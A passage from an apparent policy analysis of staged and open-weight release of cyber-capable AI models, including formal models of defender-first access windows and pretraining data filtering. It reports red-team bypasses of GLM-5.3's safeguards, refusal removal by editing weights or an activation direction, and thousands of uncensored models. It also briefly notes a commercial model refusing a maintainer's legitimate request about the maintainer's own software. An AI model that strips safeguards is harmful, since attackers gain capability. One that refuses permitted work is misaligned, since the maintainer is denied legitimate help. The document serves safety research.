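KIberblick concluded that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved, and the model card lists hacking scores but no results from the safety review. Z.ai had built three layers of protection: a filter around its hosted service, a check on a task's purpose while the model works, and refusals trained into the model. Only the refusals would still work in a downloaded copy. Z.ai said so at the time, according to *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强* in 证券时报, a Chinese financial newspaper.

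The refusals were weak. In simulated tests published on 29 September, Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed on safeguarded Claude models. They also altered the weights to suppress refusals, and Kumari reports that the model could still do most of its normal work. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells restricted access of the kind the comparison favours, so independent replication would be useful. The finding about capability already has some outside support: on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

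The 证券时报 article of 30 September included no reply from Z.ai to Anthropic's report. The company had already argued in August that an open world needs an "open shield", while acknowledging that it couldn't control how people modified the model after release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch on 17 August by warning that open-weight models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

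Two weeks was also probably too little time for most of the affected projects to make repairs. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that on 18 August, Z.ai's public register listed 2,436 flaws that its models had found, of which 53 were public and 2,383 were still under embargo. An embargoed flaw may already have a patch, so these figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 6%.

The licence also requires companies that host the model for others and have revenue above $10 billion to pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. This covers the largest cloud companies but not an attacker with a private copy. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has no such condition, and by 2 September people had downloaded it 441,348 times, against 94,403 for the full model. Anthropic's researchers used Flash to combine two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of human attention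 and $20.40 of computing.

The case is more encouraging as evidence about norms. Z.ai waited, and gave safety as the reason, even though it was trying to win customers from American companies. It also promised to widen access "through a consistent and responsible process", which Baptista and Chen thought echoed the language of Glasswing. A norm of waiting two weeks and publishing none of the safety results isn't worth much yet, but later developers could improve on it.

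### Two proposals for doing it better

Thinking Machines proposes a longer release process for future open-weight models. Selected defenders would first use a hosted version to find and repair weaknesses, as in Glasswing. Vetted defenders could also fine-tune the model on the company's servers and build their own tools. The winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, similarly fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.

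Vetted safety researchers would get access to the model's internals. Researchers with open weights have already found that a model's refusals can depend on a single direction in its internal activity, and that removing this direction removes the refusals. They couldn't have learned this just by chatting with the model. The public would get monitored access before any release of weights, so the company could see what people try to do with the model while it could still respond.

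At each point, Thinking Machines would choose the most open option that the evidence supports, so the sequence isn't fixed and doesn't have to end with open weights. It also wants the stages to move quickly, because what defenders learn from a model goes out of date as stronger models appear. The company sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning hosted models, so it has a commercial interest in that stage, but the argument for the stage doesn't depend on who runs the service.

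*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of access under which most models would stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded an agreed danger threshold but was valuable to science, verified researchers could download it under security rules, much as they can apply for health data from UK Biobank. Other researchers could experiment in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can use the model without receiving its weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

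A model could therefore stay in the middle tier for years, while Thinking Machines treats restricted access mainly as preparation for wider access. A single recipient could leak the weights, as happened with LLaMA, so the sandbox is safer for anything that would be dangerous if everyone had it.

### When to take the next step

Thinking Machines admits it doesn't yet know what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect that decision, what should pause the release, or how to measure whether society is ready. *Beyond the Binary* leaves the thresholds for moving between stages to government AI safety institutes, working with specialists in fields such as biology. It recommends safety cases, in which a developer makes a precise claim about safety and sets out the evidence and reasoning for it.

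Experts can agree on the evidence and still recommend different things. *Beyond the Binary* compares two reports on AI and biological weapons, by the US National Academies and the RAND Corporation. Both found that AI could not yet create a biological threat without substantial human expertise. The National Academies looked mostly at specialised design tools and considered the danger fairly distant, while RAND looked at general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert level. The first assessment might support watching and waiting, and the second immediate restrictions. Developers could reduce this problem by publishing, before they run the tests, the result that would permit the next stage of release.

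A condition for the defenders' stage that required maintainers to fix every reported flaw would almost never permit a release. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers patched 532 of the flaws Anthropic reported, or about 3.2 a day. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 still open in November, even if nobody reported another one. A workable condition would have to name the most important software, such as the hundred programs whose failure would affect the most people, and require that most users had installed the fixes.

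Counting flaws is also a poor way to measure readiness, because the counts depend on who checks them. In one experiment that noze describes, people examined 759 crashes and confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws. Attacking the defences would be more informative. Before the defenders' stage, testers could use the restricted model to attack copies of typical hospital, bank and local government networks. After the stage, they would repeat the attacks on copies with the patches and settings those organisations had actually installed. If the success rate fell from 60% to 20%, the stage had provided real protection. If it hardly changed, the developer would have to find out whether more time would help or whether nobody was installing the fixes.

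#### What should stop a release

A developer could decide to stop a release if testers defeat the safeguards more than, say, 10% of the time. If Anthropic's figures are right, that rule would have kept GLM-5.3's weights private. But it would probably block every capable open-weight model, since refusals are so easy to remove. A developer can therefore use this kind of rule for a hosted stage, but the limit for publishing weights has to depend on what the model can do without safeguards.

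Even that may not be strict enough. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, and further training alone raised the score for building attacks from 24.4% to 54.4%. Another group with enough skill and computing power could have tried the same with the older weights. An evaluation before release should estimate how much more capable a well-funded group could make the model with further training. The gpt-oss study did this for an attacker with at least a million dollars.

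Evidence can also arrive only after the next stage has begun. Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within days of its public release, after two months of restricted access to Mythos Preview. If the weights had been released at that point instead, the discovery would have come too late. This is a good reason to put a public hosted stage before any release of weights, and to make it long enough for outsiders to attack the safeguards.

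Stopping a release has drawbacks beyond the lost use. One day after the US government's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Z.ai promoted GLM-5.2 by arguing that access to leading AI shouldn't be revocable at any moment, according to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026). A halt may reduce safety if it sends users to a less careful provider. Once a rival's release has given attackers a substitute, there is also a reason to release the model faster, because defenders outside the programme still don't have it.

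### Who gets early access

Starting Glasswing with twelve large technology companies makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with each invitation. A fix to a browser or a cloud service can reach hundreds of millions of users. But these companies already have some of the best security teams. A town council or a small hospital may be an easier target, and it cannot expect an early invitation.

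Organisations outside a programme can still benefit from it. Anthropic has sent reports to 680 open-source projects, several times the number of organisations in Glasswing. But a volunteer who receives twenty reports and no help with the repairs might reasonably prefer access to the model. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argues open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too. KIberblick mentions a commercial model that refused a maintainer's request to analyse a flaw in the maintainer's own software.

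The exclusion matters less if there are good alternatives. Axios notes that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without restricted models, which are often expensive and hard to get. The security firm Aisle claimed that its own system beat Mythos in several tests, but it has a commercial interest in that claim, and small organisations may not be able to afford its product either.

Nationality is a harder barrier. Glasswing's members come from more than 15 countries, which leaves out most countries. According to 证券时报, 100 security companies, including China's main security vendors, had built GLM models into their products and operations by mid-September. Defenders in a country without a leading laboratory may have to wait for an invitation from an American or Chinese company, or for the release of open weights.

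Inviting more defenders also makes a leak more likely. Suppose each recipient has a one in a thousand chance per year of leaking its access or having it stolen. The chance of at least one leak in a year is about 1% with 12 recipients, 15% with 160 and over 99% with 5,000. If the provider hosts the model, it can cancel a stolen login, so it can invite thousands of defenders. If recipients hold the weights instead, a leak can't be reversed, so the group has to stay small.

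Members of a vetted group also have mixed motives. A security company with exclusive use of the best model has an advantage over smaller competitors, so it may not want the next stage to start soon. Developers should ask for its evidence about flaws and repairs, but shouldn't let it decide when the current stage ends.

A lottery would make early access fairer and its effects easier to measure. If a programme had 1,000 qualified applicants and room for 200, the developer could choose the 200 at random and admit the others six months later. It could then compare how quickly the two groups fixed known flaws, and how often attackers broke into each, to see how much early access helped the organisations that received it.

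## How long defenders should have a model first

Selected defenders may not have time to finish their repairs if they get a model only briefly before everyone else. If they have it to themselves for too long, attackers may find a similar model elsewhere while defenders outside the programme go without. Several papers from 2026 analyse this trade-off mathematically. They disagree on how long the head start should be, mostly because they assume different things about what attackers can do in the meantime.

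### A race between patch and attack

Landolt and colleagues model the interaction between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first and announces a window of W weeks in which only the defender has the new AI model. The attacker has to use the previous generation until the window ends. The laboratory can also release the new model to both sides at once (W = 0), or keep it from both.

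The defender and attacker then race to patch or exploit the same software flaws. Each attempts one step a week, and a better AI model makes each step more likely to succeed. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write a working attack, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it. Once ready, the attacker can attack every week. Each attack does one unit of damage until the patch ships, then less as users install it over about nine weeks.

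If a step succeeds with probability κ each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. Adding up the steps gives the average time for a single flaw, using the success rates that Landolt and colleagues estimated for two Anthropic models:

| | Both steps and tools from Claude Opus 4.6 | With Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Defender ships a patch | 13.2 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Attacker has a working attack | 11.7 weeks | 7.1 weeks |

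The capability gap between attacker and defender matters more than the capability level they share. If both sides switch to Mythos Preview, the defender saves three weeks but the attacker saves more than four and a half, so the defender falls further behind. If only the defender switches, the patch ships after 10.2 weeks on average, before the attack at 11.7.

The full model, which also covers patch installation and attacks built from patches, has the same pattern. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the defender's score rose only slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22, and attacks became about a quarter more frequent. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had only Opus 4.6, the score rose to −9.47 and attacks became about a quarter less frequent than with equal access.

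The laboratory also loses something by waiting. Its payoff is

payoff = defender's score − c × weeks of delay

where c is the cost of a week's delay. The best window ends when another week of protection is no longer worth c.

#### Where the numbers come from

Landolt and colleagues took the speed of patch installation from published industry data. Nobody has measured the weekly success rates, so they had GPT-5.1 estimate them from test results while playing five different experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. To allow for disagreement among the five, they drew 150 random sets of rates for each of four steps from one AI model to a better one. Giving the better model to the defender first was the laboratory's best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws. The figure was highest for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which improved attackers' abilities the most.

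These percentages probably overstate how certain the result is. One AI model played all five roles, so they could easily share a mistake, and the draws vary the success rates but keep the rules of the race fixed. With the panel's rates for GPT-4o, the defender would be ahead instead, shipping a patch after about 35 weeks on average, while the attacker would need 39.

The length of the window is even less certain. In calculations for the release of Mythos Preview, the best window was typically 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 weeks with two. The calculations allow at most three flaws, while real maintainers may face hundreds. Landolt and colleagues also had no public data on the cost of delay, so they chose a value at which the laboratory faces a real trade-off. Some early access was best across the range of costs they examined, but the best length changed with the cost. They present the result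 as support for early access, not for a particular number of weeks.

In a direct test, researchers would give teams of defenders and attackers the same undisclosed flaws, let some teams use the new model and others the old one, and time each step. If the new model sped up the development of tested patches as much as it sped up attacks, there would be less reason to keep it from the public.

### Whom withholding delays

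Landolt and colleagues assume that attackers can't get anything like the new model until the laboratory releases it. Commey allows that attackers may steal the model, distil it or download a rival's, so withholding the new model delays only people who have no such alternative.

Commey distinguishes three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can work to obtain a substitute. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are a large, scattered group that includes companies, hospitals and volunteers who maintain software.

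In Commey's model, sophisticated attackers find a substitute at a constant yearly rate λ_S, and defenders do so at a constant yearly rate λ_D. His illustrative starting values are λ_S = 0.95 and λ_D = 0.70, which give average waits of 1.05 years for attackers and 1.43 years for defenders.

#### Why withholding can favour attackers

The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). With Commey's rates, that is 39% for attackers and 50% for defenders after one year. An immediate release would have given the model to both groups, so by that date it adds

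expected gain = q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to the group. If it is equally useful to both, the group that finds substitutes more slowly gains more from release. Withholding therefore gives sophisticated attackers an advantage whenever λ_S is larger than λ_D. A criminal group can buy stolen access, for example, while a hospital's lawyers would forbid it.

Release can also help attackers more than defenders. If attackers' rate is 0.2 and defenders' is 1.5, release adds about 3.7 times as much to attackers' expected capability as to defenders', because most defenders would have had a substitute within the year anyway. The same can happen if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence. Opportunistic attackers are a separate problem, because they have almost no substitutes and gain nearly the full value of the model. A government could be certain that foreign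 spies already have an equivalent and still have good reason to keep the model from thousands of petty criminals.

#### When release becomes better than control

Commey combines these effects in a simplified version of the model, in which harm rises in proportion to attackers' capability. The faster sophisticated attackers find substitutes, the less harm withholding prevents, so release may become better than controlled access above some rate:

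threshold λ_S = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

The discount rate ρ measures how much less a future year counts than the present one. θ is society's net loss from releasing the model divided by all the harm sophisticated attackers could do with it, both calculated as if those attackers could never get a substitute.

With Commey's discount rate of 0.35 and an invented θ of 0.6, the threshold is 0.525 a year, so release is better if sophisticated attackers would need less than about 1.9 years on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.9, the limit is less than four months. If θ is 1 or more, because of severe opportunistic misuse or permanent losses, controlled access is better no matter how quickly those attackers could find a substitute. If θ is negative, because the other benefits are so large, release is better even if they have no substitute.

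#### Four policies

The fuller version compares four policies. Its score for each one is

welfare = discounted total of (benefits − harm) − one-time loss

The one-time loss covers effects such as being unable to recall published weights. Harm now depends on the gap between attackers' and defenders' capability, and grows faster as the gap widens. Commey calculated the scores at his starting values, then at 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs spread across chosen ranges. He repeated the calculations with narrower and wider ranges.

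| Policy | Score at the starting values | Best policy, main ranges | Best policy, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Defender-first window, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% | about 24% |
| Open weights with safeguards at once | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions at once | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The percentages are shares of the combinations Commey tried, not probabilities that a policy is right. They also change a lot with the ranges. Controlled access was best in only 7.7% of the combinations in the narrow ranges but nearly tied with immediate safeguarded release in the wide ones.

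Assumptions about misuse and benefits matter at least as much as how quickly attackers catch up, so two people who agree about attackers' speed may still choose different policies. Controlled access was best 2.5% of the time in the quarter of the main range with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the quarter with the most. Its share fell from 31.5% to 6.5% between the lowest and highest quarters for the benefits of wider access, and from 25.3% to 12.9% between the slowest and fastest quarters for attackers' substitution.

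At the starting values, the best window lasted 1.72 years. Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation, since it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed. The window was also only slightly better than immediate safeguarded release, and 118 of the 642 cases where it came out ahead across the main ranges were near ties.

Commey also added a delay between the release of the weights and their effective use. With the same starting values, immediate safeguarded release beat the window only when defenders put the model to use sooner than sophisticated attackers did.

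### The chance that a window works

A window gives defenders a useful head start only if they deploy protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Commey's formula for the probability of this is

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute and τ is the length of the window. The fraction is the chance that defenders finish before attackers if both have unlimited time. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes. With constant rates, knowing when the first side finished tells us nothing about which side it was, so the two chances can be multiplied.

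Suppose, for illustration, that defenders take three months on average to deploy protection and attackers take five months to find a substitute. The yearly rates are then μ = 4 for defenders and λ = 2.4 for attackers.

| Length of window | Defenders finish first | Attackers finish first | Neither finishes before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 14% | 8% | 78% |
| Three months | 50% | 30% | 20% |
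| Six months | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| Unlimited | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |

In this example, a two-week window, about as long as Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights, is usually too short. Extending it to three months helps a lot, but going beyond that adds little because attackers are likely to have a substitute by then. Faster deployment would help more than a longer window. If defenders needed only six weeks on average to deploy, a three-month window would succeed about 71% of the time, which is better than an unlimited window at the original speed.

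A long window can also be nearly useless. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, so a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time. An unlimited window does hardly better.

Assuming constant rates makes short windows look better than they probably are. It gives defenders some chance of finishing on the first day, but real patches need testing and hospitals can't restart every machine at once. If deployment always took exactly three months, a two-week window could never work, and any window longer than three months would work about 55% of the time.

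The formula also describes one typical deployment. It doesn't count the organisations that never received the model, and it assumes that the protection works and that no recipient leaks the model. Developers would need to estimate the probability separately for each important kind of software, because deployment times differ so much.

### Liability and the attacker who hurries

How fast defenders work depends on their tools and on how much they choose to spend. A company that doesn't pay for the damage it causes may spend too little. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) studies how to combine a defender-first window with legal liability for harm.

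In Gans's model, a bank and an attacker search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs every flaw it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. Liability gives the bank a reason to search harder. Full liability might seem best, since the bank would then bear the whole cost of a breach.

But an attacker who expects the bank to repair flaws quickly has a reason to hurry. As an invented example, suppose that moving from half to full liability makes the bank spend $3 million more on its search. The extra search would prevent $5 million of expected harm if the attacker kept the same pace, but the attacker speeds up, so it prevents only $2 million. Society is $1 million worse off than with half liability, even though the bank is safer.

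A window weakens this effect because the bank can search before the attacker has the model. Gans finds that the best level of liability never falls as the window gets longer, and that full liability is best once the window is long enough. But delay also keeps the model from other users, so a shorter window with partial liability can still be better overall.

These results apply when the bank starts with little exposure to attack. They may not hold for an old system with thousands of flaws, where fixing one barely reduces the attacker's options. Researchers could look for the hurrying effect by comparing how quickly attackers exploit new flaws before and after a country raises companies' liability for breaches. If the speed didn't change, there would be less reason to limit liability.

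### Testing on a few users first

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) uses a window for another purpose, to find out how harmful a system is. A developer can release the system to everyone or first test it on a limited number of users. After the test, the developer or a regulator decides whether to release it widely or withdraw it.

Society should release the system immediately if its value to another user is greater than the harm that user's access causes:

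v − i ≥ (N + χ) × e

Here v is the system's value to a user, i is the expected harm to that user, and e is the expected harm that each user causes to each person. There are N people, and χ is the developer's exposure to harm, which is 1 if the developer suffers as much as an ordinary person and 0 if it doesn't suffer at all. An unregulated developer can charge users v − i, so it releases the system whenever v − i ≥ χ × e, ignoring the harm to the other N people.

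Suppose a system is worth $100 to each user and does that user $10 of harm. Each user also does a hundredth of a cent of harm to each of a million people, or $100 in total. Society loses about $10 for every user, but the developer still wants to release the system to everyone.

#### Why a fine may not be enough

Making developers pay for the harm they cause would solve the problem if they agreed with society about the risks, but Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic. A developer that thinks its system is harmless expects to pay nothing, so liability doesn't change its decision. Limited liability weakens payment after the fact further, since a company can't pay damages that exceed its assets. Charging in advance for expected harm is difficult because the right charge depends on the developer's private beliefs, and the developer could pretend to be pessimistic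 to lower it.

Guerreiro and colleagues instead propose that a regulator set the size of the test and use the results to decide on wider release. When immediate release would do more harm than good, the best number of test users is

test users = K × (αΛN / K)^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of K

K is the number of users that guarantees the test will reveal something, and α describes how quickly the chance of learning rises with the number of users. Λ is the expected future gain per person from the information, divided by the net harm of giving one more person access during the test.

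Suppose there are a million people, K is 10,000, α is 0.5 and Λ is 0.01. The best test has 2,500 users and a 50% chance of producing useful information. A developer that is more optimistic about the system might put Λ at 0.02 and test it on 10,000 people. Developers therefore tend to test systems on too many people and release them too early.

Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare using the regulator's own estimate of the risks, so this policy is the best one according to that estimate. If the regulator is too pessimistic, it will block useful systems, and the proof won't reveal the mistake. One check would be to publish the regulator's forecast before each test and compare it with the results. Testing also has no value in their model if the test release is irreversible, because the regulator can't act on what it learns.

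### Where the models disagree

The models give different advice partly because they describe different situations.

| Model | Can attackers get a similar model during the window? | What early access is for | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landolt and colleagues | No | Patching flaws before attackers can use them | Delay for the laboratory |
| Commey | Yes, at a constant rate | Deploying protection before attackers find a substitute | Delay, and lost benefits for people outside the programme |
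| Gans | No | Finding and repairing a bank's flaws | Delay for other users |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | The model has no attackers | Learning how harmful the system is | Harm during the test |

The length of a window depends most on what alternatives attackers have. If they find a substitute in five months on average, they have about a two-thirds chance of finding one within the 168-day window that Landolt and colleagues calculated. The last weeks of that window would then protect much less than their calculation implies. Within five months, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on one test of building attacks, so the assumption that attackers stay a generation behind for 168 days looks too favourable to defenders.

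The models also differ in how attackers react to defenders. In Gans's model, the attacker works faster when the bank defends itself better. In Commey's, attackers choose how hard to look for a substitute, but their effort doesn't depend on what defenders do. If announcing a window makes attackers try harder to steal the restricted model, λ rises during the window and Commey's formula is too optimistic. Laboratories could look for this effect by comparing attempted break-ins before and after they announce restricted models.

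Better AI doesn't necessarily mean that defenders need exclusive access for longer. Landolt and colleagues found that the best period of exclusive access is longer when the improvement from one model to the next is bigger. Gans found that when search tools improve for both attackers and defenders, staged access becomes worthwhile in more cases, but the period need not get longer. These results are compatible because a bigger improvement makes exclusive access more valuable, but defenders with faster tools may also need less time to use it.

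The disagreement is sharper over whether a laboratory's own interests would make the window too short or too long. Landolt and colleagues warn that a laboratory may choose too short a window because it bears the cost of delay. Commey thinks it may restrict access for too long because controlled access protects its subscriptions and its hold over customers. Both can be right, because a laboratory that keeps a model from all paying customers loses money every week, while one that sells hosted access and withholds only the weights may profit from the restriction.

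Who should get early access depends on the purpose of the restricted release. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as an example of restricting release to learn about risks, but Anthropic chose the project's members to defend software. A developer that wants to do both may need a second group of early users who are more like the general public.

### What nobody has measured

Commey lists six quantities that his model needs and that remain unmeasured:

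1. How long sophisticated attackers need to get an adequate substitute by any route.
2. How much time and money different kinds of defenders need to get a substitute they can legally use.
3. How long it takes to turn access to a model into tested protection that people have installed.
4. How many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do.
5. How much extra defence comes from including more people, and whether a given capability is cheaper to turn into attacks or into protection.
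6. How often providers' safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long it takes to get an exception, and whether sensitive material can stay on the defender's own systems.

The lag between closed and open-weight models roughly indicates the first quantity, but only for attackers who wait for a public download. Hugging Face's trouble with hosted models shows that the sixth quantity can matter in an emergency, but not how often it does.

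*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a study of Project Glasswing, provides the best evidence on the third. Mosk compared the flaws disclosed in the software of 13 Glasswing members with the flaws disclosed in the software of Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. The data cover about 177,000 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026.

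Relative to the Chinese firms, Glasswing members more than doubled their disclosures and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. This supports the idea that early access helps defenders find flaws before attackers do.

A lower exploited share doesn't show that attacks became rarer, because the number of exploited flaws did not change. Suppose a firm's disclosures rise from 1,000 to 2,500 and attackers exploit 14 flaws each time. The exploited share falls from 1.4% to about 0.6%. The extra repairs may still prevent later attacks, which a one-month measure would miss. Mosk also couldn't observe whether users installed the patches, so the study measures repair by the vendor but not the full time until users are protected.

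The comparison has other limits. Anthropic chose the members, and Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules, although Mosk found no sign that those rules changed around the launch. The study also can't show what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone at once, which is the alternative in the formal models.

One of Mosk's findings is relevant to the fifth quantity. Independent researchers who had worked only on Glasswing members' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. They had no access to Mythos Preview. Early access for large firms may therefore help outsiders a little by freeing independent researchers to search the outsiders' code, an effect that none of the formal models includes.

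*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) addresses the other half of the fifth quantity by giving AI agents the same flaws to exploit and to repair. Some of these flaws had no public fix at the time, and the study tests whether further attacks defeat the repairs. This is a much better comparison than separate scores for attack and defence, but it leaves out the effort of choosing victims and installing repairs on millions of machines.

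The first and third quantities matter most for choosing the length of a window. Developers could measure the third during their next defender-first release by asking every recipient to record when it got access, when each tested fix was ready, and when half and then 90% of the affected machines had installed it. The first is harder to measure because thieves don't disclose when they succeed. A developer could at least record when each comparable model became available, at what price and with what hardware, and combine those dates with confidential estimates from intelligence agencies.

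## Releases that cannot be undone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted, and outside testers found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could have stopped offering the weights, but anyone with a copy could have kept using and sharing it.

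People also copy released models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a search of Hugging Face that found 3,471 models, published between January 2024 and March 2026, whose trained refusals somebody had deliberately removed. Users had repackaged each one an average of 2.4 times, in compressed versions that can run on consumer hardware. Deleting an original leaves those copies in place, under other accounts and on other sites.

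A licence can forbid harmful uses, but it is hard to enforce when the developer can't see who is using the weights. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations of Chinese military use of Meta's open-weight models, which the models' licence explicitly prohibited.

### The value of waiting

A developer that keeps its weights private can still publish them later, but it can't withdraw them once they are published. Tse and colleagues call this asymmetry a defining feature of open-weight risk management. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value".

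Suppose a good outcome is worth 10, a bad one costs 20, and waiting reveals which it will be. A developer that waits will release the model only if the news is good, so it never suffers the loss of 20. It does pay for the delay, at a cost of c. If p is the chance of a good outcome, the two choices are worth

release now = 10p − 20(1 − p)

wait = 10p − c

| Chance of a good outcome | Value of releasing now | Cost of waiting | Value of waiting |
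|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 1 | 5 |
| 80% | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| 90% | 7 | 3 | 6 |

At 60%, immediate release does more harm than good, but the model is still worth keeping for a possible later release. At 80%, immediate release would do more good than harm, but waiting is better still. At 90%, immediate release is better than waiting. Waiting is better whenever c is below 20(1 − p), the expected loss that waiting avoids, which is only 2 at 90%.

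#### When waiting doesn't help

The example assumes that waiting always reveals the truth. Suppose it reveals an existing danger only half the time, and the developer releases the model whenever no danger has been found. At 60%, with 1 subtracted for the delay, waiting is worth 1 instead of 5. If it reveals an existing danger only a quarter of the time, waiting is worth −1, and the developer would do better never to release the model.

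A developer who keeps a model's weights on a private server for six months learns almost nothing about what the public would do with them. The developer learns more by letting people use a hosted version, and can still withdraw access. The option-value argument is therefore much stronger for a period of hosted use than for keeping the model private.

Lost benefits can be permanent too. If a hospital suffers a break-in that the model would have helped prevent, a later release won't undo the damage. These losses are part of c, and they grow as the delay gets longer. If each month of waiting loses 0.5 in value, then in the 60% case the whole value of waiting is gone after a year.

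A rival may also publish an equally capable model while the developer waits. If that is certain to happen, waiting avoids none of the harm. If the chance is one in two, waiting avoids only half the expected loss. In the 90% case, waiting would then be worthwhile only if the losses from the delay were less than 1.

Irreversibility also matters less as a model ages. Nobody can recall GPT-2's weights, but there is no longer any reason to, because much better text generators are easy to get. A release that can't be undone is most dangerous while the model offers abilities that attackers can't find elsewhere. Thinking Machines similarly argues that a model held back today can become less risky as defences improve.

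Developers could measure how much they learn from delaying a release by recording their estimate of the chance of serious harm before and after each delay. If the estimates hardly ever changed, and defences hadn't improved either, the delays would be postponing the benefits of release and achieving very little.

### Filtering the training data

A safeguard that still worked after release would change these calculations. Suppose it reduced the harm of a bad outcome from 20 to 5 and the value of a good one from 10 to 9. With a 60% chance of a good outcome, releasing now would be worth 3.4 instead of −2. Waiting would be worth 4.4 after subtracting 1 for the delay, so its advantage over releasing now would be much smaller than without the safeguard.

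People who have a model's weights can remove its trained refusals. Researchers have tried to make safeguards added after training more durable, but Casper and colleagues found that when independent teams attacked these safeguards, the best survived only several hundred steps of further training, each a small adjustment of the weights. A more promising approach is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material.

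O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted the models to be ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon, so they filtered the text in two stages. The first stage kept any document with fewer than two terms from a list of suspicious words, which was over 91% of the main dataset. A small classifier then assessed the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, including many harmless ones.

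The test was a set of harmless questions on related biology. The standard multiple-choice version is a poor measure, because a model that always picks the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made one version that dropped the questions other models could answer without reading them, and a second that hid the alternative answers. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version, but showed no noticeable loss on unrelated subjects.

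The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, but the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. Training on unrelated text didn't give the models this knowledge either, although it quickly undid the other safeguards in the study.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody puts it in the prompt or gives the model a search tool. Adding a second safeguard after training helped with this, but no combination of safeguards worked when testers both retrained the model and supplied the information. The models were also weaker than other open models of their size. Multiple-choice questions can't measure whether a model would help with real laboratory work.

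#### How much resistance is enough

O'Brien and colleagues admit that ten thousand steps isn't much in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text. Getting that text may be the main obstacle. The harmless test questions and accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material might be harder to collect.

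Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering mainly affected predictions about viral proteins, and the effect was greater in larger models. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. However, further training on the missing sequences restored almost all the lost ability, for no more than about $80 even with the largest model.

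This is discouraging because developers usually publish the weights of such models, and much of the data they might leave out of training is already public. Filtering should therefore work best alongside access controls on new, sensitive data.

Other work from 2026 aims to make filtering more precise or harder to undo. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest was as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering whole documents only reduced performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing. Performance fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects.

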